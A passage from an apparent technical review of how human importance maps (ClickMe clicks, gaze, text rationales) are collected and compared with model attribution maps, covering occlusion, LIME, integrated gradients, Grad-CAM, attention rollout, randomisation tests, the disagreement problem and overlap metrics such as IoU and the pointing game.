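Averaging the squares over many pairs of players gives a human importance map for each picture. A game had 110 pictures and took about 20 minutes. Players were paid roughly $8 an hour, which comes to about $120 for the 46 players in the first experiment. The main obstacle to a larger dataset was finding two players at the same time. The published collection covers only 200 images from ImageNet, a large public set of labelled photographs. More skilled pairs, who needed fewer squares, produced maps with sharper peaks.

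ClickMe, which Linsley and colleagues described in 2018, replaces the student with an image network. The player sees a photograph with its label and paints the parts that are most informative for recognising the object. The network receives only the painted patches, each enlarged to roughly double its size so that it can recognise the object within a few seconds. The round ends when the correct label is among the network's top five predictions or after seven seconds, and players score more for finishing sooner. Between February and September 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, and the top scorers received gift cards. Players nearly always painted the faces of animals and favoured the fronts of vehicles, including engines, cockpits and wheels.

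Linsley and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that players learned to paint whatever their network partner responded to. If they had, their maps would record what they thought the model used. The average player saw 380 pictures, while there were 1,000 categories, so players had little chance to learn what worked for each. The 200 most active players also had a success rate of 53.6% in both the first and second halves of their games.

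The maps still have weaknesses. Each image has only 2.4 maps on average. The researchers kept every map, including those from the roughly half of rounds in which the network never recognised the object. A round that ends early records only the first parts the player painted, so a map, like a film-review rationale, may omit other parts that also support the answer.

### Where people look

Eye trackers record where people look and for how long, without people having to judge anything. A person may look at something because it is bright or unusual, and can recognise an object without looking straight at it, so gaze doesn't show what someone considers a reason. Researchers also usually record gaze while people view pictures freely, which makes it hard to connect gaze with recognition. Because eye tracking is expensive on a large scale, some datasets track mouse movements instead. SALICON, the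 best known of these, covers about 10,000 images.

The Clicktionary maps had a correlation of only 0.14 with SALICON's maps of the same pictures. Linsley and colleagues tested whether ClickMe's or SALICON's maps better identify the parts that people need. They showed 120 people partly hidden pictures for 400 milliseconds each and asked whether each picture contained an animal. One group saw the most important parts according to ClickMe, and the other saw those according to SALICON. The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible, while the SALICON group needed the whole picture to reach its best. This is strong evidence that ClickMe players had chosen useful parts, though the test used only 80 pictures and a question that suits maps focused on faces.

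Giving viewers a task makes gaze more informative. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, recorded the gaze of 49 students as they viewed 200 photographs of people. Twenty-two students described the scene, and the other 27 chose a person in it and said what that person was paying attention to. The average gaze maps for the two tasks had a correlation of 0.658, so the task changed where people looked. A gaze map made for one task may therefore be the wrong standard for a model that performs a different one.

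### How far people agree

If people disagree about which parts matter, no model can match all of them. Researchers therefore measure how well people agree with one another and use the result as a human ceiling, the highest score they expect a model to reach.

In ClickMe, two randomly chosen players' maps of the same picture have an average rank correlation of 0.58. Two players' maps of unrelated pictures still correlate at 0.18, partly because players tend to paint near the centre. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used a split-half correlation instead. They randomly divided the players into two groups, averaged the maps within each group and compared the averages. The mean correlation over 1,000 splits was 0.66. The three Clicktionary experiments found 0.79 to 0.88 on a similar measure, with many more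 players per picture. Averaging reduces the effect of individual differences, so a split-half correlation rises as researchers add people, even if any two of them agree no better than before.

For text, DeYoung and colleagues report agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranges from 0.618 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.854 for checking claims, though the latter comes from only 24 documents. For three of the datasets, they compared each annotator with the majority vote. That vote includes the annotator's own marks, so agreement looks higher than it would between two people.

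Agreement in gaze is much lower. In the experiment by Christian and colleagues, the mean correlation between two viewers was 0.272 for the task about attention and 0.248 for describing the scene. When researchers divide a model's score by the ceiling, one model can therefore appear close to human and another far from it, even if their raw scores are almost the same. The best captioning model in Christian and colleagues' experiment had a correlation of 0.243 with viewers on the attention task, which they report as 88.8% of the human level. The best-matching of the 84 image networks that Fel and colleagues tested reached only 38% of the ClickMe ceiling, which works out at a correlation of about 0.25.

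Dividing by a low ceiling also magnifies small differences between models. An improvement of 0.025 in the raw correlation adds 10 percentage points if the ceiling is 0.25, but less than 4 if it is 0.66.

A model can exceed the average correlation between two viewers, so that average isn't an upper limit either. Suppose each viewer's map combines a pattern shared by all viewers with individual noise, and that the correlation between any two viewers is $r$. A model that reproduced the shared pattern exactly would then have a correlation of $\sqrt{r}$ with each viewer, because only one of the two maps would contain noise. For $r = 0.272$ this is about 0.52, more than twice what the captioning model achieved. The model's score of 88.8% therefore means that it predicts a viewer's gaze almost as well as another viewer's gaze does, but it could still improve considerably. Its maps were diffuse and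 changed less between the two tasks than people's did.

### Whose expectations?

Low agreement between annotators may come from noise, which averaging over more people removes. It may also reflect lasting differences between groups, which averaging hides. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected rationales from 744 people in six groups, defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). The texts came from two sentiment datasets and a set of common-sense questions. Annotators chose their own labels before marking the evidence, because people are often wrong about why others chose a label.

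People who choose different labels naturally mark different words, so Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only where all six groups had chosen the same label. This left 152 to 209 items per dataset. White annotators' rationales were on average closer to those of the other groups, while those of young Black annotators differed most, especially on sentiment.

They then compared the groups' rationales with attribution maps from 16 language models. On the sentiment datasets, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones within each ethnic group, except among White annotators on one dataset. The differences were modest, with an average gap of 0.054 between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups on an overlap score from 0 to 1, where the models averaged 0.29. The common-sense questions showed no large differences between groups. A model that predicted a group's labels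 well did not necessarily match that group's rationales, so comparing accuracy across groups could miss this kind of bias.

These results are suggestive, but they depend on one annotator per group for each item. With six groups, some gap between the best and worst match would appear by chance. The similar pattern across 16 models is weaker evidence than it appears, because every comparison used the same annotations and an unusual set of annotators would affect them all. The groups were also less clear-cut than their labels, since many people registered as Latino described themselves as White in the survey, and the researchers replaced them.

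For specialised tasks, the relevant expectations are those of experts. DeYoung and colleagues had medical doctors mark all the evidence in some of the articles on clinical trials. They expected doctors to agree and did not have a second doctor mark the same articles, so the level of agreement between doctors, which would serve as the human ceiling, is unknown.

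## How do researchers find out which input parts a model relied on?

Researchers have to infer which input parts a model relied on from how its output depends on its input, because the output alone doesn't show this. Some attribution methods change the input and run the model again. Others use gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes in the input.

### Five methods and their formulas

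In the formulas below, $S(x)$ is the model's score for a label, such as "locomotive", on the input $x$, and $E_i$ is the importance of input part $i$.

Occlusion removes one part and measures how far the score falls:

$$E_i = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with part $i$ hidden, for example behind a grey patch. A photograph divided into 100 squares takes 101 runs of the model, one on the full photograph and one with each square hidden. For language models, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same procedure with words or pieces of words, masking each one and measuring the change in the log-probability of the text the model generated.

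Occlusion can miss parts that back each other up. If either the engine or the overhead wires would be enough for the label, covering only one of them changes nothing. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes several parts at once:

1. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts missing.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which parts are present.

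The fitted weight $w_i$ is the importance of part $i$:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\; \sum_n \pi_n \Bigl(S(x^{(n)}) - b - \sum_i w_i z_i^{(n)}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $z_i^{(n)}$ is 1 if copy $n$ still has part $i$ and 0 if not, $\pi_n$ makes copies that resemble the original count more, and the last term keeps the weights small. SHAP, a related method, estimates how much adding part $i$ changes the score, averaged over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

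Input gradients need no altered copies. They measure how steeply the score rises or falls as each pixel changes slightly:

$$E_i = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass through the network gives this value for every pixel. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value.

Integrated gradients, which Prasad and colleagues used for text, adds up the gradients along a path. The analyst chooses a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any input, such as a black picture, and moves from it to the real input in small steps:

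$$E_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and reported that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough in practice. The importance scores add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness.

Grad-CAM works with a late layer of an image network instead of the pixels. This layer consists of many coarse grids $A^k$, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to find how much that pattern matters for the label, then adds up the grids in those proportions and discards negative values:

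$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the picture. In ResNet50 the grid usually has only 7 by 7 cells, which is why Grad-CAM may not separate a nose from a mouth.

### A model that gets two different rankings

Suppose a toy classifier scores "locomotive" from two numbers, the strength of the engine's shape, $a$, and the strength of the rails, $b$:

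$$S(a,b) = 3\min(a,1) + b$$

The engine can add at most 3 points, so once $a$ reaches 1, a clearer engine doesn't raise the score. In one photograph, $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, so the score is 4.

The gradient for the engine is 0, because the score no longer changes with $a$. The gradient for the rails is 1. Integrated gradients starts from $a = b = 0$. The score's slope with respect to $a$ is 3 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so it averages 1.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the engine an importance of 3. The rails get 1, and the two add up to 4, as completeness requires.

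| Method | Engine | Rails |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 1 |
| LIME, removing whole parts (with $\lambda$ near 0) | 3 | 1 |

If people expect the classifier to rely on the engine, it fails the pointing game with gradients and passes it with integrated gradients. Both calculations are correct, but the gradient measures the effect of a slight change to the engine, while the other methods measure what the engine adds compared with no engine. The second measurement is closer to what most people mean by relying on something. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that plain gradients are inadequate, using a function that levels off in the same way.

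Methods that compare the input with a baseline can also give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(a,b)$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$. Integrated gradients gives all the importance to $a$, because $a$ is smaller along the whole path from the baseline to the input. The calculation behind SHAP gives each input half. Occlusion gives each input the full 1, because removing either one takes the score to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that choosing between the first two results is "somewhat subjective".

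### Attention weights

Most language models and many recent image models are transformers, which contain components called attention heads. For each word or image patch, a head assigns weights to the words or patches available to it. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on a mixture of their contents in those proportions. It is tempting to treat the weights as a ready-made attribution map. Attention rollout combines them across layers by multiplying the layers' tables of weights together:

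$$R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2\hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)$$

where $A_l$ holds the average weights in layer $l$, and $I$ accounts for information that bypasses attention.

The objection is that an attention weight measures how much of a word a head passes on, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. Researchers disagree about how serious this objection is. Critics showed that very different attention weights could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the model's actual weights may still partly explain its prediction, even if other weights would have led to the same one.

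Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested whether the attention heads that resemble people are the ones that matter. Volunteers completed sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B, while the researchers recorded their brain activity with EEG and tracked their eyes. Seventeen language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters did a text version of the task. A head got a high "brain score" if its outputs differed between the eight kinds of sequence in the same way as people's brain responses did.

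To measure whether a head mattered, Pinier and colleagues copied its output from an intact prompt into a scrambled one and recorded how much more likely the right answer became. The correlation between this effect and the brain score was close to zero, averaging 0.017 across the models. They then switched heads off in order of each score and measured how much more accuracy fell than when they switched off random heads. This extra loss peaked at 42.6 percentage points for heads ranked by measured effect, with 12.5% of heads removed, and at 12.8 points for heads ranked by brain score, with 24.5% removed. Removing brain-like heads still hurt accuracy more than random removal in 15 of the 17 models, so those heads did contribute something.

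The most direct evidence about attention weights comes from "novelty heads", which attend to a symbol that appears only once. In every model, their attention correlated with where people looked, with a mean correlation of 0.373. Yet in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, removing 800 of them lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. Some of the heads that mattered most also attended to the unrepeated symbol, so where a head attended did not show whether the model used its output.

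The main comparison covers only one kind of task and one averaged brain signal. Pinier and colleagues also removed novelty heads from the Llama model on eight further tasks, including retrieval and prose, and on seven of them this did less damage than typical random removal. Removing a head may also do little damage because other heads can do the same job. Other results are more favorable to attention. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025), which used artificial logic problems where the relevant inputs are known, a simple sum of attention weights was among the three best methods. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compared attention rollout with Grad-CAM on 200 pictures of foot ulcers. Grad-CAM's maps matched the wound better on two of three measures, but rollout did slightly better when the researchers deleted or restored the highlighted pixels and checked how the output changed. Attention weights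 may therefore be informative for some models and tasks, but they need the same checks as any other attribution map.

### Randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that reflects what a network learned should change substantially in both cases.

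Maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. But maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of input gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many layers they randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which only marks sharp changes of brightness. Such output can look convincing because the edges in a picture often belong to the object that people expect to matter.

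Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. Randomisation scrambled the signs of the scores, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input. In MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, the background is black. If black pixels have the value 0 and the baseline is also black, every background pixel gets an importance of exactly 0, whatever the network has learned. An untrained network would then score 100% in the pointing game, because the highest-scored pixel could only lie on the digit. Bang and colleagues avoided this problem by using plain gradients in their MNIST experiment.

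A developer can run these tests before computing any alignment score and should rule out any method that fails. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network's weights, and the map may still mark the wrong parts of the input as important.

### Disagreement between methods

Different methods ranked the toy classifier's input parts differently, and the same happens with real models. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Twenty-one said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction.

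Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), input gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. They used a network that sorted news articles by topic. For each pair of methods, they compared the two lists of the 11 most important words and calculated the share of words that appeared in the same position in both. For most pairs, the share was below 10%. This measure is strict because two methods that pick the same words in a different order can score 0. When order did not count, input gradients and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words.

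For images, how well the methods agreed varied widely from pair to pair. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the input parts may explain the difference, but they did not test the same methods at both sizes.

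Attribution methods may disagree because they measure different things, so disagreement does not show that every map is wrong. But if someone compares two models using a different method for each, the difference they find could come from the methods rather than the models. Practitioners also had no established way to choose between methods. In an online study, 86% of responses to conflicting explanations came from practitioners who either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

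### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can do no better than guessing on certain questions. For example, models A and B might each take one input and output 0 at the baseline, $x' = 0$, and 1 at the actual input, $x = 1$. Model A reaches 1 early and is flat around $x = 1$, while model B stays at 0 until $x = 0.9$ and then climbs steeply. A method that satisfies completeness must give the input an importance of 1 in both models. But a small change to $x$ doesn't affect A's output and greatly affects B's, so you can't tell from the importance which model is sensitive to that change.

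The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under four conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the importance it would have alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- The question concerns changes within some range around the actual input, and the baseline includes values outside that range. A black picture usually does.
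- The models under consideration include all those that combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this.
- The method has to work for every such model, including the least favourable.

Under these conditions, any rule for reading the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

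A method's sensitivity to a spurious cue is the chance that it flags a model that responds to the cue, and its specificity is the chance that it doesn't flag a model that ignores it. Flagging models by a fair coin toss would give 50% for both.

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients if the changes are small enough, since plain gradients measure exactly what happens near the input. The theorem is also less relevant to removing a part completely, which takes the input to the baseline. Integrated gradients correctly measures the effect of complete removal for both models in the one-input example, but it may not with several inputs. For $\min(a,b)$ above, it gave $b$ an importance of 0, although removing $b$ would take the score to 0.

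A worst-case result doesn't show whether the methods work on networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well the methods could tell, for example, whether the output was sensitive to changing an input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables of data, but on images every method was near chance. These image tests examined single pixels, but an alignment score only requires finding the region that matters. The theorem also covers groups of inputs, but the experiments don't show how often the methods fail on regions in practice.

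*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to prefer regions or phrases. It proves that scoring correlated inputs separately can fail even on very simple functions, and that scoring groups of inputs can overcome this.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether a model responds to a 10-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. This is feasible for one watermark in one picture but would take a lot of computation for a whole test set.

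### Averaging, deletion and second opinions

Alignment scores usually average over hundreds or thousands of inputs, and defenders of attribution maps can argue that errors on single pictures then matter less. This is true of random errors. Suppose $m$ is the share of a network's reliance that really falls on the expected region, and the method's estimate for picture $j$ is $m + c + \varepsilon_j$, where $c$ is a constant error and $\varepsilon_j$ a random one with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average over $n$ pictures is

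$$\bar{m} = m + c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\varepsilon_j$$

If the random errors are independent, the last term has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If the true share is 60%, the constant error is −15 points and the random errors have a standard deviation of 30 points, an estimate from one picture is nearly worthless. Averaging over 900 pictures reduces the random error to 1 point, but the average settles near 45% because adding pictures doesn't reduce the constant error. Guided backpropagation is a real example of a constant error, since its maps would favour edges in every picture.

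Subtracting one model's score from another's removes the constant error only if that error is the same for both models. This is reasonable to expect for two copies of ResNet50 but doubtful for different architectures. *HiLRP* (2026) applied 14 earlier attribution methods to ten image networks and found that each method failed on at least one family of networks. It used the pointing game, which tests whether a method locates the object, not whether the method is faithful to what the model used. But when other methods find the object in the same network, the failure probably comes from the method. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found that different methods become unstable on different networks.

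Deletion tests can expose a systematic error. The researcher removes the parts that a map ranks highest and measures the fall in the probability of the model's original answer:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{\setminus R})$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the input without the top-ranked parts $R$. Removing the same number of random parts gives a chance baseline. The reverse test keeps only the top-ranked parts, like the sufficiency measure that Carton and colleagues applied to human rationales. If a map highlights the engine but the classifier relies on the rails, deleting the highlighted squares will barely change the output.

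The main weakness of deletion tests is that an input with a part removed may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the score may fall just because the input looks strange. *SCENE* (Zheng and Pamuksuz, 2024) gives the example of masking "love" in "I love this movie", which leaves an incomplete sentence with no sentiment. The paper instead uses a language model to fill the gap with plausible words and measures how the prediction changes. Deletion tests also favour occlusion, because it ranks parts by almost the same quantity that the tests measure.

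Comparing several methods helps if their errors are unrelated. In Krishna and colleagues' tests on tabular data, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, so agreement within either pair adds little evidence. Comparing a gradient method with a perturbation method is more informative, but the two may still make the same error. For example, all five methods that Clark and colleagues tried highlighted a watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it.

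### The evidence for transformers and large language models

For transformers, one of the better-supported options in 2025 and 2026 is layer-wise relevance propagation with special rules for attention. The original method divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that transformers need extra rules for two operations: multiplying attention weights by the contents of words, and rescaling the values in a layer. AttnLRP is a widely used set of these rules. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which analyses why language models fail on realistic tasks, uses AttnLRP because it is more faithful than the alternatives.

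*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) studied transformers trained on the gene activity of individual cells. The researchers compared relevance propagation with integrated gradients, gradient × input, attention rollout and a random ranking before choosing it as their main method. They had to select the relevance propagation rules separately for each architecture, so a good result on one transformer may not carry over to another.

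There is also evidence against relevance propagation. The classic version ranked in the lower part of the table in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, on the same logic problems where attention did well. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) documents cases in which relevance propagation gives different results from removing one part at a time. HiLRP was tested on five image transformers that reduce their resolution from layer to layer. In those tests, attention-aware rules without extra provisions for the reductions failed, with total relevance falling to zero in four of the networks and more than tripling in the fifth.

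It is also harder to tell which parts of a prompt a large language model relied on when it writes several sentences before answering, because the answer may depend on the prompt only through an intermediate sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces importance back through the generated text to the prompt. On two sets of questions, with versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, this beat direct attribution in all 40 deletion tests, by 11% on average. The gain held for all five attribution methods the researchers started from, which suggests that how importance is traced through the generated text matters as well as the choice of method.

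Most of these comparisons come from researchers proposing their own method. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its method came first on all five deletion measures in one comparison. The measures may also be unreliable. HiLRP found that Faithfulness Correlation, a popular measure, did not separate good methods from bad on modern image transformers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) showed that a common type of deletion test, which weakens words in proportion to their scores, is unfair when methods give different average scores, because more of the text survives for some methods than for others. After correcting for this, the researchers found that some methods picked out a few words that were enough for the answer, while others spread importance over many. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box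 Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adds that a language model may produce much the same text from memory after the relevant sentence is removed, so a small change in the output doesn't prove that the map was wrong.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested importance scores for 116 features inside a language model, rather than for input words, by strengthening or weakening each feature and measuring the effect on the output. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect, and they did not reliably show whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

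No method is therefore a safe default for transformers. The most defensible procedure is to compare several methods on the model in question, as the single-cell researchers did, and to edit the input directly where a conclusion depends on the result. Developers who control the training can also make deletion tests more trustworthy by training the model on inputs with parts removed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution method as faithful only if its scores predict the effect of removing parts and the model has seen such inputs during training. A drop in the model's score after a deletion is then less likely to come from the input being unfamiliar, but this does not help with models already in use.

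## How are the two compared and turned into a score?

Researchers use several rules to compare a human importance map with an attribution map, and these rules can give very different numbers for the same two maps.

Suppose people mark 20 pixels of a 100-pixel image as important. An attribution method picks out the 25 pixels that most affected the model's output, and 15 pixels are in both sets. Then 5 pixels are only in the human set, 10 are only in the model's set and 70 are in neither.

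### Overlap between two sets

Intersection over union (IoU), the rule used for the locomotive photograph, divides the 15 shared pixels by the 30 pixels in at least one set, which gives 0.50. It reaches 1 only if the two sets are identical, so it falls when the model ignores parts that people marked or uses parts that they did not.

Boggust and colleagues add two measures that separate these errors. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the human-marked parts that the model used. Saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the parts the model used that people marked:

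$$\text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|} = \frac{15}{20} = 0.75, \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|} = \frac{15}{25} = 0.60$$

Elsewhere in machine learning, GTC is called recall and SC is called precision. Either is easy to maximise alone. A map that highlights all 100 pixels has a GTC of 1, and a map that highlights a single marked pixel has an SC of 1. IoU is never higher than the lower of GTC and SC, and for these maps it is only 0.20 and 0.05.

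Researchers who work with text often combine the two coverages into an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|G \cap S|}{|G| + |S|} = \frac{30}{45} \approx 0.67$$

The overlap is the same as before, but the F1 score is higher than the IoU of 0.50, so an F1 score from one paper can't be compared with an IoU from another. Measures with nearly the same name can also differ. In the "IOU F1" of DeYoung and colleagues, a phrase that the model picked out counts as a match if it overlaps enough with a phrase that people marked, and F1 is calculated from these matches. If people marked "a truly superb film" and the model picked out "truly superb film", the IoU of the two phrases is 3/4, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the phrase counts as a full match. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses "IOU-F1" to mean plain IoU between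 sets of words.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which evaluates explanations of hate-speech classifiers, lists further weaknesses of comparing sets of words. Such measures don't account for differences in importance between words in a set, or for words that are equivalent. A model that relies on "superb" gets no credit if the annotator marked only "excellent", although either word justifies the label.

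### The peak and the total inside the region

The pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, depends only on where the map's peak lies. In the 100-pixel image, the map gets a hit if its peak is one of the 15 shared pixels and a miss if it is one of the 10 that only the model used. Two maps that pick out the same 25 pixels can therefore get opposite results.

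Bang and colleagues report both IoU and the pointing game because the two measures have different weaknesses. IoU penalises a model for relying on a small part of an object, which the pointing game doesn't do. But a single stray pixel that barely changes the IoU can turn a hit in the pointing game into a miss.

Ties for the highest score cause another problem. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examined the pointing game in Quantus, a software package for evaluating explanations. This version counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the region people marked. LIME and KernelSHAP score whole regions, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can share the top score. If 10 pixels tie and people marked only 2 of them, the map gets a hit, although a pixel drawn at random from the 10 would hit only 20% of the time. Drawing one tied pixel at random removed most of the two methods' advantage.

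Another option is to add up all the importance inside the human region and divide by the total:

$$M = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} E_i}{\sum_i E_i}$$

Baniecki and colleagues call this mass accuracy. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, calls it the energy-based pointing game when the region is a box. Suppose the attribution method puts 60 of 100 units of importance on the 15 shared pixels, 1 on the 5 that only people marked, 25 on the 10 that only the model used, and 14 on the remaining 70. The pixels people marked then have 61 of the 100 units, so $M$ is 0.61.

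This measure uses the whole map and needs no threshold, but small scores spread over a large background can lower it considerably. Before computing it, the evaluator also has to decide how to handle negative scores, which many methods produce for parts that count against the label. Setting them to zero treats those parts as unimportant, while taking absolute values treats them as important.

Rank accuracy counts only the highest-scored pixels, so faint scores spread across the rest of the image don't affect it. It takes as many top-scored pixels as people marked, here 20, and gives the share that lies in the marked region. If 13 of the top 20 do, rank accuracy is 0.65. Across the chest X-ray networks and attribution methods that Baniecki and colleagues compared, mass accuracy and rank accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.92, so choosing one over the other would rarely have changed the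 order of the results.

### Rankings and correlations

Average precision is common for text because attribution methods give every word a score but annotators usually give a yes or no. Suppose a sentence has ten words, people marked three of them, and the model's scores put those three in first, third and sixth place. Going down the ranking, the evaluator stops at each marked word and calculates what share of the words so far were marked. The shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and their average is 0.72. In general:

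$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

where $P_k$ is the precision among the top $k$ words and $R_k$ is the share of all marked words found by then. Errors near the top cost most. If the first marked word slips from first to second place, average precision falls from 0.72 to 0.56, but if the last one slips from sixth to seventh, it falls only to 0.70.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) averages this figure over all texts to get the mean average precision, which Zheng and Pamuksuz also use. DeYoung and colleagues report a nearly identical quantity, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall at every possible threshold.

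When the human map has graded scores too, researchers can correlate the two maps. The Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (E_i - \bar{E})(H_i - \bar{H})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (E_i - \bar{E})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (H_i - \bar{H})^2}}$$

where $H_i$ is the human score for part $i$. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) applies it to 33 images, comparing the average gaze of viewers with heatmaps of risk from GPT-4o. The Spearman rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and then applies the same formula.

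If one pixel has a score of 1,000 and the others have scores between 0 and 10, the Pearson correlation depends almost entirely on that pixel. Rank correlation avoids this by using only the order of the scores, but it gives the order of unimportant parts as much weight as the order of important ones. Random differences in how people and the model rank a large, irrelevant background can therefore lower the score.

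For two yes-or-no maps, both correlations give the same result. In the 100-pixel image it is

$$\frac{15 \times 70 - 5 \times 10}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 25 \times 75}} \approx 0.58$$

### What would a random map score?

These scores are hard to interpret without a chance baseline. If 25 pixels are chosen at random, they share 5 pixels on average with the 20 that people marked, so the IoU is about 5/40, or roughly 0.13. The table compares the example with random maps, which use 25 random pixels for the set-based measures, one random pixel for the pointing game, and equal importance everywhere for mass. The last column shows what the results would be if people had marked 80 pixels.

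| Measure | Example | Random, 20 marked | Random, 80 marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Coverage of the human region (GTC) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coverage of the salient region (SC) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Pointing game | hit or miss | 20% | 80% |
| Mass inside the human region | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of the two sets | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

An SC of 0.60 is therefore three times the chance level if people marked 20 pixels, but well below it if they marked 80. Large marked regions also limit how high the IoU can be. Even if all 25 of the model's pixels lay among 80 marked ones, the IoU would be only 25/80, or 0.31, compared with 0.24 for a random map.

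Bang and colleagues saw this effect with their three smile detectors. When they counted all facial skin as the expected region, the top-scored pixel lay inside it in over 99% of pictures for every network, although the networks relied on different features. They attribute this to the size of the region, which also contains most of the smaller regions.

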